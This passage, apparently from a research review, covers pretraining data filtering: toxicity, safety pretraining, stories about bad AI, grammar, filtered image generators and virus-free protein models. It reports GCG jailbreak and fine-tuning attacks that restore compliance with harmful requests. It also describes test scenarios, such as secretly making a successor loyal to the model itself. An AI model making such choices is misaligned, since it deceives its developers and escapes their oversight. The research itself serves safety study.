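| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
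| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained only on C4 when neither was treated, but less toxic with any treatment. Adding 4chan data helped most when it made up 10% of the training data. At higher shares, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the C4-only model.

Comparing the models at the same steering strength overstates the benefit of the 4chan data, because medium and strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss about twice as much as the C4 model's. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, which means that the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by almost half, compared with about a quarter for the C4 model. This difference suggests that the 4chan data didn't simply make toxicity easier to edit without side effects.

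The fairest comparisons are between treatments that leave the two models with similar losses, such as medium steering of the 4chan model (2.85) and strong steering of the C4 model (2.88). With these treatments, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With lighter steering, the 4chan model does better on both tests. Its advantage is therefore large on ToxiGen, which also supplied the texts for the probes described above, and modest or absent on RealToxicityPrompts.

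The results with direct preference optimisation (DPO) are more convincing. This common post-training method trains a model to make the better of two answers more probable. It barely helped the C4 model, whose score on RealToxicityPrompts went from 31.2 to 29.7. After the same training, the model with 10% 4chan data scored 13.0 and the one with 20% scored 16.0, and the losses of all three models differed by at most 0.04. On ToxiGen, the model with 15% scored lowest. Plain fine-tuning on good answers showed the same pattern, but the gain was only about two points.

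Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the C4 model and 38.5% for the model trained with 10% 4chan data. With so few requests, the difference could easily be due to chance.

All of these experiments add text from an extreme forum, 4chan, to the already filtered C4 corpus, which isn't quite the reverse of filtering an ordinary corpus. 4chan also differs from C4 in being full of slang, argument and replies, and some of the benefit may come from those rather than from its toxicity.

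### Training on only the safest text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, came to a similar view by removing text from the training data of models with 1.7 billion parameters. They used classifiers to score web pages for harm from 0 to 5, and trained one model only on pages that scored 0.

All the models were then trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and almost none of them complied with such requests afterwards. The differences appeared when Maini and colleagues trained the models a little further on school mathematics problems. Such training tends to weaken a model's refusals, even though the problems contain nothing harmful.

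| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on pages scoring 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons based on the same pages | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags on harmful text | about 8% |

The rewritten pages keep the facts and add context. In one, a web page about a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

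The table is stronger evidence that the added text helps than that filtering harms. The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is small compared with the later falls. A cut-off at 0 also removes every page with even a mildly sensitive subject, much more than a toxicity filter would normally remove. The model therefore lost much ordinary knowledge about violence, prejudice and crime along with the harmful examples.

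The warning tags provide this study's closest evidence about representations. During pretraining, Maini and colleagues inserted a tag at random places in harmful text. When the trained model generates text, a program compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. This works only if the model has learned to predict which continuations will become harmful. After the training on mathematics, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded when the tag had been introduced only in instruction training, compared with about 8% when it had been used from the start. A model can hardly learn to predict the tag during pretraining if the corpus contains no harmful text.

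O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on this study's filtered and unfiltered models. In one attack, they trained the models on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The filtered models resisted slightly better on average, but not consistently. In another, they only put such examples in the prompt, and the filtered models were particularly vulnerable. Biothreat knowledge had been far harder to restore by training in the models that O'Brien and colleagues had filtered to remove it.

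### Filtering out stories about bad AI

The third kind of text describes AI systems that deceive people, seize power or resist being switched off. A model trained on many such descriptions might learn to associate AI with this behavior, and then behave that way when its prompt identifies it as an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion weights.

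For the filtered model, a word list removed general discussion of AI and passages about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. Other models were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AI systems in difficult situations chose either the bad action or the good one.

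The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents for the 2,671 questions based on articles, but none for the 1,503 based on textbooks. The table gives the share of bad choices. The last column gives that share for the article questions after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

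| Pretraining text | Articles | Textbooks | Articles, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| AI text removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Bad AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Good AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| AI text removed, good AI added | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% |

Here filtering did improve the model's behaviour, by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. Missing knowledge alone wouldn't explain this, because a model that had learned nothing about how an AI should behave would pick the bad option half the time, and the filtered model's rate moved away from 50%. The model presumably drew on what it had learned from text about decent behaviour in people.

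On a personality test, though, the filtered model's answers became more random, so it scored worse than the unfiltered one on traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. The size of the main effect is also uncertain. The unfiltered model was the most likely to choose an option by its position, and because every question appeared in both orders, this habit pulls its score towards 50%. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect the habit rather than a worse disposition. Each model also came from a single training run.

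Adding examples of good AI behavior helped much more than filtering. These examples often show an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it, so they teach the model about misconduct as well as good conduct. Combining them with filtering roughly halved the remaining bad choices on the article questions before post-training, but made little difference afterwards.

The model trained on extra stories about bad AI behaved worst before post-training, but afterwards it made fewer bad choices than either the filtered or the unfiltered model. This resembles the result with 4chan, and Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation. But when they added the same kind of stories only in the last tenth of training or later, the model's rate of bad choices after post-training was still about 42%, compared with 33.5% for the unfiltered model. They can't fully explain the difference, so these results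 are weak support for giving models bad examples on purpose.

### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues propose reconciling these results with the success of filtering against bioweapons knowledge by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Knowledge, in their sense, is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. If a filter removes the documents that explain how a virus binds to a cell, little else in the data will explain it. A propensity, such as insulting people or trying to comply with any request, requires no precise facts. They suspect that filtering can durably remove knowledge but not propensities, and that the idea that bad data makes good models applies only to propensities.

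The evidence suggests that filtering affects a model's propensities. It halved toxic output in Longpre and colleagues' study and cut bad choices by about a third or more in Tice and colleagues' study. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares deleting toxic sentences with deleting as many harmless ones, a control that most of this work lacks. Deleting the toxic sentences, which made up 3.39% of the sentences in a small training corpus, significantly reduced the model's social bias. Deleting harmless sentences did not reduce bias as much, and both deletions hurt performance slightly and equally.

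Finer-grained methods can reduce toxicity more. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training, which lowered toxicity by up to a factor of ten. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), rewriting toxic passages before training also reduced toxicity substantially.

The hypothesis holds up better as a claim about durability. Filtering makes a model abusive less often by default, but the model can still be abusive when prompted. Even the Olmo model trained only on C4 scored 31 for toxicity when given openings that invite abuse. A few examples in a prompt are enough to show a model what tone to take, and anyone can write them. A prompt can also supply missing biothreat knowledge, but only if the attacker already has a passage containing the answer.

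Rathi and Radford offer a different explanation. To recognise toxic text, a model filtered for toxicity must judge how people are using familiar words, because it lacks the cue of untrained words described earlier. This fits the results of Longpre and colleagues, where filtering most impaired the detection of disguised abuse. It also fits the finding that 4chan data helps later training, if that training relies on the model's ability to recognise toxicity.

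This explanation doesn't easily account for the sizes of these effects. Adding 4chan improved the accuracy of the toxicity probes by only about one point but more than halved toxicity after DPO. Either a slightly better representation has a very large effect on post-training, or probe accuracy doesn't measure what matters. The explanation also does little to show why filtering might make propensities easy to restore. The two accounts therefore partly explain different things, and both could be true.

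The two accounts make different predictions in some cases. Suppose a developer removes all instructions for confidence tricks, which are precise knowledge expressed in everyday words. O'Brien and colleagues' account implies that the model should stay ignorant of the tricks. Rathi and Radford's implies that it should also be hard to teach the model to refuse questions about them, because the questions contain no unfamiliar words that identify the subject. The opposite case is abuse in a coded slang that occurs nowhere else. A model that has never read the slang should learn to refuse it easily, even though abusiveness is a propensity. None of these studies tested either case, and none removed both a body of knowledge and a propensity from the same corpus with the same kind of filter.

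## Concepts rebuilt from indirect evidence in text and images

If a model still has some knowledge of botulism after its training data was filtered to remove medical text, it may have inferred that knowledge from related text or learned it from a passage the filter missed. The experiments described so far can't distinguish these explanations, because no filter finds every sentence about a subject as broad as medicine. To distinguish them, researchers need a concept so narrow that they can find and delete every direct example. The only evidence left is then indirect, meaning data that never shows the concept but allows a model to infer it.

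Grammar has many such concepts. A grammatical construction has an exact definition, a parser can search millions of sentences for it, and two short sentences are enough to test whether a model has learned it.

### Grammar with one construction missing

The usual method is filtered-corpus training, which Abhinav Patil and colleagues introduced in 2024. They delete every sentence that contains a chosen construction, train a new model from scratch on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on the full text. They test both models on minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences where only one is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), the doctoral thesis of team member Jumelet, presents the same experiments.

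The team wrote 15 filters and applied each one separately to about 3 million sentences from English Wikipedia. They then cut every filtered version to 2.4 million sentences to equalize their size. On each version they trained five transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, and five LSTMs, an older kind that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Each model had about 67 million weights.

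One filter deleted every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, like "of lights" in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear." These made up 18.5% of all sentences. The verb has to agree with "sketch", but a model that goes by the nearest noun, "lights", will prefer "don't". The remaining text still included sentences like "The sketch doesn't appear", which show that a verb agrees with its subject, and sentences like "She bought a sketch of lights", which show that a sketch of lights is a kind of sketch. A model that has learned both can combine them to choose "doesn't".

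The transformers mostly managed this, losing 7.9 points of accuracy on these pairs while the LSTMs lost 23.2. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retested the unfiltered transformers in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* and found they scored about 90%, so the filtered ones still got roughly 82% right on a construction absent from their training data.

Across all the filters, accuracy on the deleted construction fell by an average of 4.6 points to 68.8% for transformers, and by 5.4 points to 66.7% for LSTMs. These drops removed a fifth to a quarter of the models' above-chance accuracy. The biothreat filters described earlier removed about half of the above-chance accuracy on multiple-choice questions and nearly all of it on cloze questions.

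The transformers' worst result came from one of the smallest filters. English allows "Only Bill would ever complain" but not "Even Bill would ever complain". Sentences in which a word like "ever" follows "only" made up 0.09% of the corpus, and deleting them lowered accuracy by 29.3 points for the transformers but only 6.9 for the LSTMs. The amount of text removed was therefore a poor predictor of the loss in accuracy. A model can learn from other sentences that "ever" goes with "not" and "nobody", but it must also work out that "only" belongs with these words, and "only" doesn't look or behave much like a negation.

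Accuracy also hides some of the loss. Jumelet measured how strongly each model preferred the grammatical sentence, as

log p(grammatical) − log p(ungrammatical),

and found that filtering tended to shrink this margin. Where the unfiltered model had a large margin, the filtered one could lose much of it and still pass the test. A concept can thus become a good deal weaker in a model before a pass-or-fail test detects anything.

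Each filter also left the most closely related constructions in the training data. Models trained without sentences like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" were still trained on sentences like "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer", where the verb also has to agree with a noun other than the nearest one. A developer who filters out a whole subject removes closely related material too, so these results probably overstate how easily a model could rebuild a concept after that kind of filtering.

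### A category that forms without its main use

In a related experiment, Jumelet looked inside the models. Words like "ever" and "any" belong in sentences where a general statement implies a more specific one. "Mary didn't write a paper" implies that she didn't write a linguistics paper, so "Mary didn't ever write a paper" is grammatical. "Mary ever wrote a paper" is not, because "Mary wrote a paper" doesn't imply that she wrote a linguistics paper. Linguists call this property of a sentence its monotonicity.

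Jumelet trained LSTMs on a corpus that contained no "ever", "any" or similar words. Probes fitted to the activations could still distinguish sentences that allow such words from sentences that don't. The models had learned the category that governs "ever" without training on the word, presumably because the same category helps to predict other text.

Jumelet tested whether the models also used this category by checking whether their judgements about "ever" drew on the same information as the probe, and found a significant overlap. The overlap remained even when the training text lacked these words in the specific type of sentence being tested. So when the models accepted "ever" in an unfamiliar place, they seem to have relied on a general category built from other sentences.

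### A child's worth of text

Linguists have long argued that children master some rules of grammar after hearing almost no sentences that demonstrate them, so part of this knowledge must be innate. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested this argument on language models in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. They trained the models on 10 to 50 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of five, and about three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. At each size, they compared a version of the text that had no direct evidence for the rules with one that had the same number of sentences but included direct evidence at its natural rate.

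The study covers four rules, but the researchers put back direct evidence for only two. One is about reflexive pronouns. In "The boy said the girl likes herself," "himself" would be wrong because the pronoun has to refer to the girl. The other is about forming questions. To turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front rather than "did," although "did" comes first. The table gives the transformers' accuracy, where guessing would get 50%.

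| Words of training text | Pronouns, no direct evidence | Pronouns, with it | Questions, no direct evidence | Questions, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 52.8% | 53.4% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| 30 million | 57.6% | 57.3% | 54.7% | 53.3% |
| 50 million | 65.1% | 62.1% | 53.8% | 54.1% |

Direct evidence made no consistent difference to how well the models learned either rule. With pronouns, the filtered model improved steadily as its training text grew, although none of the added sentences demonstrated the rule, so it must have been learning from indirect evidence. With questions, both models stayed near chance, so there was little learning for the filter to remove. Direct examples made up only about 0.2% of sentences for questions and 0.07% for pronouns, which may be too few to teach a small model anything.

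At 50 million words, the filter also unintentionally improved performance on a third rule, which governs when "want to" can become "wanna". The filtered model scored 84.9%, compared with 75.2% for the model with direct evidence. Yang and colleagues suggest that the filter had deleted many ordinary questions, so questions with "wanna" made up a larger share of those that remained.

### Finding the sentences that do the teaching

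Filtered-corpus training shows that indirect evidence exists, but it can't identify the sentences that provide it. Dai and colleagues looked for them with influence functions, which estimate how much a single training sentence affects some measure of a trained model's behaviour. If f is the model's loss on a set of minimal pairs, then leaving out sentence i changes f by approximately

(1/N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

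Here N is the number of training sentences, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on sentence i, q is the gradient of f, and H describes how the gradients change as the weights move. The score is large when training on sentence i moves the weights in a direction that also helps with the pairs. Dai and colleagues divided each score by a measure of the size of the sentence's gradient, so that unusual sentences with very large gradients wouldn't dominate the list.

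They applied this to the earlier study's 15 constructions and Wikipedia text. For each construction, they set aside the direct examples and took the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. The formula is only a rough approximation for large networks, so they tested it by retraining the models without those sentences. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences matched for length and word frequency.

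Removing the influential sentences lowered scores more than removing the random ones for every construction in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a construction's own indirect evidence lowered its score by a median of 11.4 points compared with the full model, while removing another construction's lowered it by only 0.3.

Some of the influential sentences are easy to interpret. One minimal pair tests "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", where "itself" would be wrong. One influential sentence for this pair is "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which also has a plural subject and "themselves" but no relative clause between them. For a test of "this sketch" against "this sketches", one influential sentence is "It is not positioned to compete with those products."

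The influential sentences resembled the missing construction much more in structure than in vocabulary. For the 11 constructions where the comparison was possible, the influential sentences met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences. By a standard measure of word overlap, they were only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar to the test sentences as the random ones were. A second control, which removed the 60,000 sentences with the most similar vocabulary, did less damage. If the same holds for other kinds of knowledge, filters for a forget domain will leave most of the indirect evidence in place, because they mostly look for vocabulary or topic.

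The study doesn't show what happens when a developer removes both kinds of evidence, because the researchers removed the indirect examples and kept the direct ones. For the rule about "only" and "ever", either removal alone lowered scores sharply, even though the rule had seemed secure in unfiltered models, which scored 82% on it. In the earlier study, removing the direct examples, which made up 0.09% of the training data, lowered transformers' scores by 29.3 points. Removing the indirect evidence lowered scores by 42 points more than removing random sentences did.

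Performance fell most on the constructions that models had learned least well, so some of the largest drops may reflect unreliable patterns tied to the wording of the tests. Nobody checked a sample of the 60,000 sentences by hand for direct examples that the filters had missed. The study took 270 training runs with models of 67 million weights, so repeating it on large models would be expensive.

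### A city known only by its distances

Grammar may be unusually easy for a model to rebuild because it is full of regularities. Rebuilt facts are more worrying for developers. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could combine hints scattered over many documents to infer a fact censored from its training data. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, classifies this as out-of-context reasoning, in which a model reaches a conclusion without the steps towards it appearing in the prompt or the answer.

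In their best-known experiment, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of distance and direction. One statement placed "City 50337" 16,900 km from Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but nothing in the training text identified it as Paris. The researchers used only distances to cities at least 2,000 km away and added some random error, so that no single statement would reveal the answer. They trained each model on five such places, with about 5,000 statements for each.

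When asked directly which city the number stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for choosing at random among the five cities. They could also use what they had inferred to pick the unnamed place's typical food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, giving the right answer a probability of 57%. They did not write out any reasoning in either test.

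Other tasks required combining more pieces of evidence or choosing among more possible answers. Models trained on the outcomes of single coin flips could give some indication of the coin's bias. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence, and the researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 trained models from the probabilities the models gave. Models trained on pairs of numbers could often write down the function that linked them, even x + 883, which is unlikely to appear in ordinary text. When the data came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, the models did better than chance but still poorly.

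The researchers compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks, and GPT-4 did better on all of them. They still thought models of that generation were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way, because it would require much more complex inferences from much messier data.

The city experiment is limited evidence about filtering because GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris in pretraining, including its location, language and food. The new data only added a label to attach to that knowledge. If Paris had been filtered out of the pretraining data, a model could perhaps infer that there is a place in northern France at those coordinates, but it would have no basis for connecting the place with the Eiffel Tower. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) has the same limit. It describes 20 models trained on hints about a secret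 word that never appears in the hints, but each word was a common English noun that the model had seen many times before.

### Invented creatures

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing everything the models had to learn. They named eight made-up things and arranged them in a family tree with three levels of branching. Things on the same branch shared made-up properties, as dogs and cats share muscles and fur. The researchers mixed sentences about single things and single properties into the ordinary pretraining text of models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, but never described the tree.

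They taught one further property for only one member of a pair. If "bisder" and "ruper" are the closest relatives in the tree, the text might include "bisder chubbles bragely" but nothing about whether rupers chubble. The researchers then compared how probable the model found this property for ruper with how probable it found properties that they had taught only for more distant relatives:

advantage = log p(sibling's property | ruper) − average log p(distant relatives' properties | ruper).

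The models extended a property to close relatives more readily than to distant ones. This advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the text, which left no evidence of which things belonged together.

The family tree also appeared in the activations. Sobotka and colleagues recorded the activation vector for each name and grouped similar vectors with a clustering program. The program recovered the whole tree without a mistake for a model with a billion weights, and almost without a mistake for one with 160 million. It couldn't do this before the models had read the invented facts, so neither the names nor the clustering method had produced the tree. This is perhaps the clearest case of a model building a representation entirely from indirect evidence, since no sentence in the training data mentions a category.

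Larger models were worse at grouping the invented things when all sizes had the same data, which seems to contradict the comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that a large model memorises each fact so quickly that it gains little from grouping them, and they found that larger models did memorise the facts sooner. The tasks also differ, because recognising Paris from distances requires knowledge of geography, of which GPT-4 has more, while no model has prior knowledge of bisders. Models that had already done more ordinary pretraining were better at grouping the invented things, so general competence helps. Size and competence normally increase together, so it is hard to predict from these results how a very large filtered model would behave.

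The models' reconstruction in this experiment was a guess, because nothing in the data makes it true that rupers chubble bragely. A filtered model that fills a gap by analogy will be right only where the missing thing resembles related things, and will give confident wrong answers elsewhere.

### Colours that a model could name but not draw

The training data for a model that handles both pictures and words may contain a concept in only one of those forms. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, tests whether a model can learn the concept in one form and use it in the other. Its models learned to describe pictures, answer questions about them, and draw pictures from descriptions. The pictures were computer-generated scenes of one to seven simple objects, so the researchers knew each object's colour, shape, size and position.

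To withhold yellow, for example, the researchers removed every scene with a yellow object from the drawing data but left yellow objects in the data for descriptions and questions. They also did the reverse. They compared each model with one trained with yellow in both kinds of data and another trained with no yellow at all. The model trained with no yellow serves as a retrained reference, and the table compares the results for each withheld concept with this kind of reference.

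| Concept | Drawing it after only describing it | Answering questions about it after only drawing it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour (such as yellow) | No better than the reference | No better |
| Shape (such as a sphere) | No better | No better |
| Position (such as front-left) | Better | About the same |
| Size (large) | Better | About the same |
| Count (four or more) | Better | Slightly better |

A model that could correctly name the colour of a yellow cube couldn't draw one. But a model that had never drawn a scene with four or more objects could sometimes draw one if it had learned to count them in other pictures.

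The difference probably depends on whether the drawing data still teaches the skills that the missing concept requires. A model that draws scenes with up to three objects can already draw an object and put another beside it. To draw four, it needs to repeat that step, and the descriptions can supply the meaning of "four". Yellow can be mixed from other colours of light, but drawing only red, blue and green objects doesn't train a model to mix them.

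The researchers then briefly trained the models on data that included the missing colours and shapes. Models that had only drawn a colour or shape learned to answer questions about it much faster than the reference did, and their accuracy over the recovery period was 13 to 27 percentage points higher on average. Drawing had left something useful in the model that the original test couldn't detect. But having described a colour didn't speed up learning to draw it, and having described a shape helped only slightly.

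These results come from toy scenes, with 100 test items per concept and one random seed, and another AI model judged the drawings. Small differences in the results charts could therefore be due to chance. The failure with colour is harder to dismiss because it occurred for every colour tested and in both directions.

### An image generator trained without children

An image generator trained on pictures of children and on adult sexual content may be able to combine them into abuse images, even if its training data contained none. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing children from datasets that include adult sexual content, and many companies have pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) carried out the first evaluation of this measure in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. For legal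 and ethical reasons, they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, which also combines a filtered concept with one that stays in the data.

Researchers tested more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children in captioned pictures, and the best found 94% of them. In a dataset of billions of pictures, it would still miss millions. The researchers then trained image generators on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets and had people judge the results.

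The filtered models needed only a few more attempts than the unfiltered ones to produce the substitute image. However, raters judged the children in these pictures to be at least six years older on average than those from the unfiltered models. Further training on pictures of children removed most of the remaining protection, and Creţu and colleagues showed that such training can reintroduce the concept even after perfect filtering. They conclude that current filters offer limited protection when a company keeps its model's weights private and none when it publishes them.

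The filter also changed the models' responses to ordinary requests. They had more trouble producing playgrounds and were less likely to show a young woman when asked for a "woman" or a "mother". This is probably because the filter deleted many pictures of playgrounds and mothers, which often include children, and because detectors mistake some young adults for children.

It is hard to tell how much of the concept the filtered models rebuilt and how much they learned from pictures the filter missed. The older appearance could mean that the models start from adults and adjust towards youth, or that the filter catches small children more reliably than teenagers. The models also had information from the component that turns the written request into numbers. Creţu and colleagues followed standard practice and took this component, already trained, from an earlier model. It had learned the word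 "child" from data that nobody had filtered for this purpose.

An earlier experiment removed all pictures of people from an image generator's training data, and the developers then couldn't get the model to produce a person. Because the data included no adults, the model could not use them as a basis for generating children. Creţu and colleagues note that the model was also far less general than any generator companies now offer.

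### Why arbitrary facts stay missing

In all these cases, what a model can rebuild depends on how many possibilities the retained data leave open. Once a model has learned how verbs agree and what "a sketch of lights" means, only one agreement rule fits both. A few distances are enough to locate a place on a map. By contrast, if a bank assigns four-digit codes at random, someone who knows the codes of 9,999 customers still has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the next customer's. A larger model or more text of the same kind would not improve those odds.

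Models can also fail to recover an arbitrary fact that the retained text implies. The talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* gives the example of the reversal curse, in which models trained on the statement that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Yet when Treutlein and colleagues trained models to compute a function, the models could often also invert it. The researchers suggest that the results differ because a simple function is a rule, whereas the link between two names is arbitrary, and because the models had already learned how to invert a function in pretraining.

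A concept is easiest to rebuild when the model still has its parts and has often combined similar parts in the same way. A name for the concept from other data, such as image descriptions or a ready-made text component, helps the model find the right combination but can't replace a missing part. This is why describing four objects helped a model draw them, while describing yellow didn't help it draw yellow.

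Most forget domains contain both knowledge that a model can infer from related subjects and details that it can't. A model trained on plenty of biology but no medicine could infer that a drug which slows the heart might make people faint, but not the drug's name, its usual dose or which common antibiotic makes it dangerous. Exams in medicine and virology ask for many such details, which may be one reason filtered models do so badly on them. The scores are weaker evidence of whether a model knows a subject's general principles, which it can most easily rebuild from related subjects.

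## Protein models trained without viruses

Biologists know which organism almost every protein in their databases came from. A developer can therefore remove the proteins of all viruses, or only of those that infect people, with much less doubt about what to remove than when filtering medical text. This makes proteins useful for measuring how much of a removed domain a model can reconstruct from related data.

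A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long. Biologists write each of the 20 standard amino acids as a letter, so a protein can be stored as text. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings. In the ESM-2 family, training hides some of the letters, and the model uses the surrounding letters to estimate the probability of each amino acid at the hidden positions. To do this well, it has to learn patterns that evolution has left in proteins, such as which amino acids can replace one another. Researchers use what it has learned to predict a protein's shape or the effect of a mutation. The same predictions could help someone design a more dangerous virus, so some developers leave viral proteins out of the training data.

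Maiwald and colleagues trained 23 models with the ESM-2 architecture from scratch, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Each model processed about 315 billion tokens (one per amino acid), so the filtered models trained for as long as their unfiltered counterparts.

### Filters inside filters

The models were trained on UniRef50, a database of about 50 million proteins in which each protein represents a group of similar ones. Each filter in the table removes everything the filters below it remove.

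| Filter | Proteins removed | Share of the database |
|---|---|---|
| All viruses and their close relatives in cells | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Virus families that infect organisms with cell nuclei | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

At 3 billion weights, Maiwald and colleagues could afford only the two widest filters and the unfiltered twin.

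The labels record only where a protein was found, so a protein labeled as cellular can still resemble a viral one. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, copy themselves into the genomes of their hosts, and animal genomes contain many remnants of old infections. Other cellular proteins resemble viral ones too. The widest filter therefore also removes any protein that is at least 30% identical to a viral protein over most of its length. This removes an additional 1.9 million or so cellular proteins, more than four for every viral one. Comparing the two widest filters shows how much the models had learned about viruses from these similar proteins, which are indirect evidence in the sense of the previous section.

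### A loss that grows with the model

The first test measured the loss on proteins held out of training, 5,161 of them viral and 3,000 non-viral. The second tested whether the models could predict the effects of mutations. In the experiments behind this test, biologists make many variants of a protein and measure how well each one works. The model scores a variant by comparing two probabilities at the changed position:

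score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid).

If the model has learned the protein well, it should give harmful mutations low scores. Maiwald and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the scores and the measurements in 217 experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins. The table shows how filtering out all viruses changed the results on viral proteins.

| Weights | Change in loss | Fall in the typical probability of the right amino acid | Change in mutation correlation |
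|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | 0.6% | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | 1.9% | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | 7% | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | 12% | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | 16% | −0.124 |

On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by at most 0.008 at any size, which is less than 1% in probability. The filter therefore had almost no effect on performance in the retain domain on this test.

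As in language models, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Small models learn little about viruses even without a filter, so filtering has little to remove. In the mutation test, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 between the smallest and the largest model without the filter and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models therefore kept 36% of the improvement (95% interval 13 to 60%), although their training data contained no proteins labelled as viral. On non-viral proteins, they kept 99% of the improvement.

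At the two largest model sizes, filtering did less damage to predictions of a viral protein's stability than to predictions of its fitness (how well it does its job for the virus). That makes sense, because the same physics governs how any protein holds its shape, while a viral protein's job may have no counterpart in a cell. The result is tentative because the main collection had only six viral stability experiments.

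The cellular relatives mattered more to the larger models. Removing them as well added 0.036 to the viral loss at 650 million weights and 0.086 at 3 billion. In the 3 billion weight model, the largest, the widest filter raised the loss by about 0.26 in total, so removing the relatives caused about a third of the increase.

### Reading contacts from attention

Both of those tests use the models' outputs. The third test is a probe, which provides the best evidence here about what the models represent.

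A protein folds up, so amino acids that are far apart along the chain can end up touching. When one of a touching pair changes in the course of evolution, the other often changes to fit. A model that has to fill in one of them therefore does better if it takes the other into account, and this shows up in its attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly each position draws on every other. Maiwald and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to them:

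p(i and j touch) = σ(b + Σ wₖ · aₖ(i, j)).

Here aₖ(i, j) is the attention between positions i and j in the model's k-th attention head, and the probe learns one weight wₖ for each head. For a protein with L amino acids, they took the L pairs at least 24 positions apart that the probe rated most likely to touch, and measured what share touch in the known structure.

They fitted the probe to just 20 non-viral proteins and tested it on 1,403 viral proteins and 1,403 non-viral ones matched for length. The probes of medical text may have learned medical words from their own labelled examples, but this probe had no viral examples to learn from. If it finds contacts in a viral protein, the model's attention must be arranged for that protein much as it is for non-viral ones.

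When all viruses were removed from the training data, the probe's precision on viral proteins fell by 1.58 percentage points in the model with 150 million weights, 1.70 in the one with 650 million and 2.80 in the one with 3 billion. In the largest model, its precision on non-viral proteins rose by 0.60 points.

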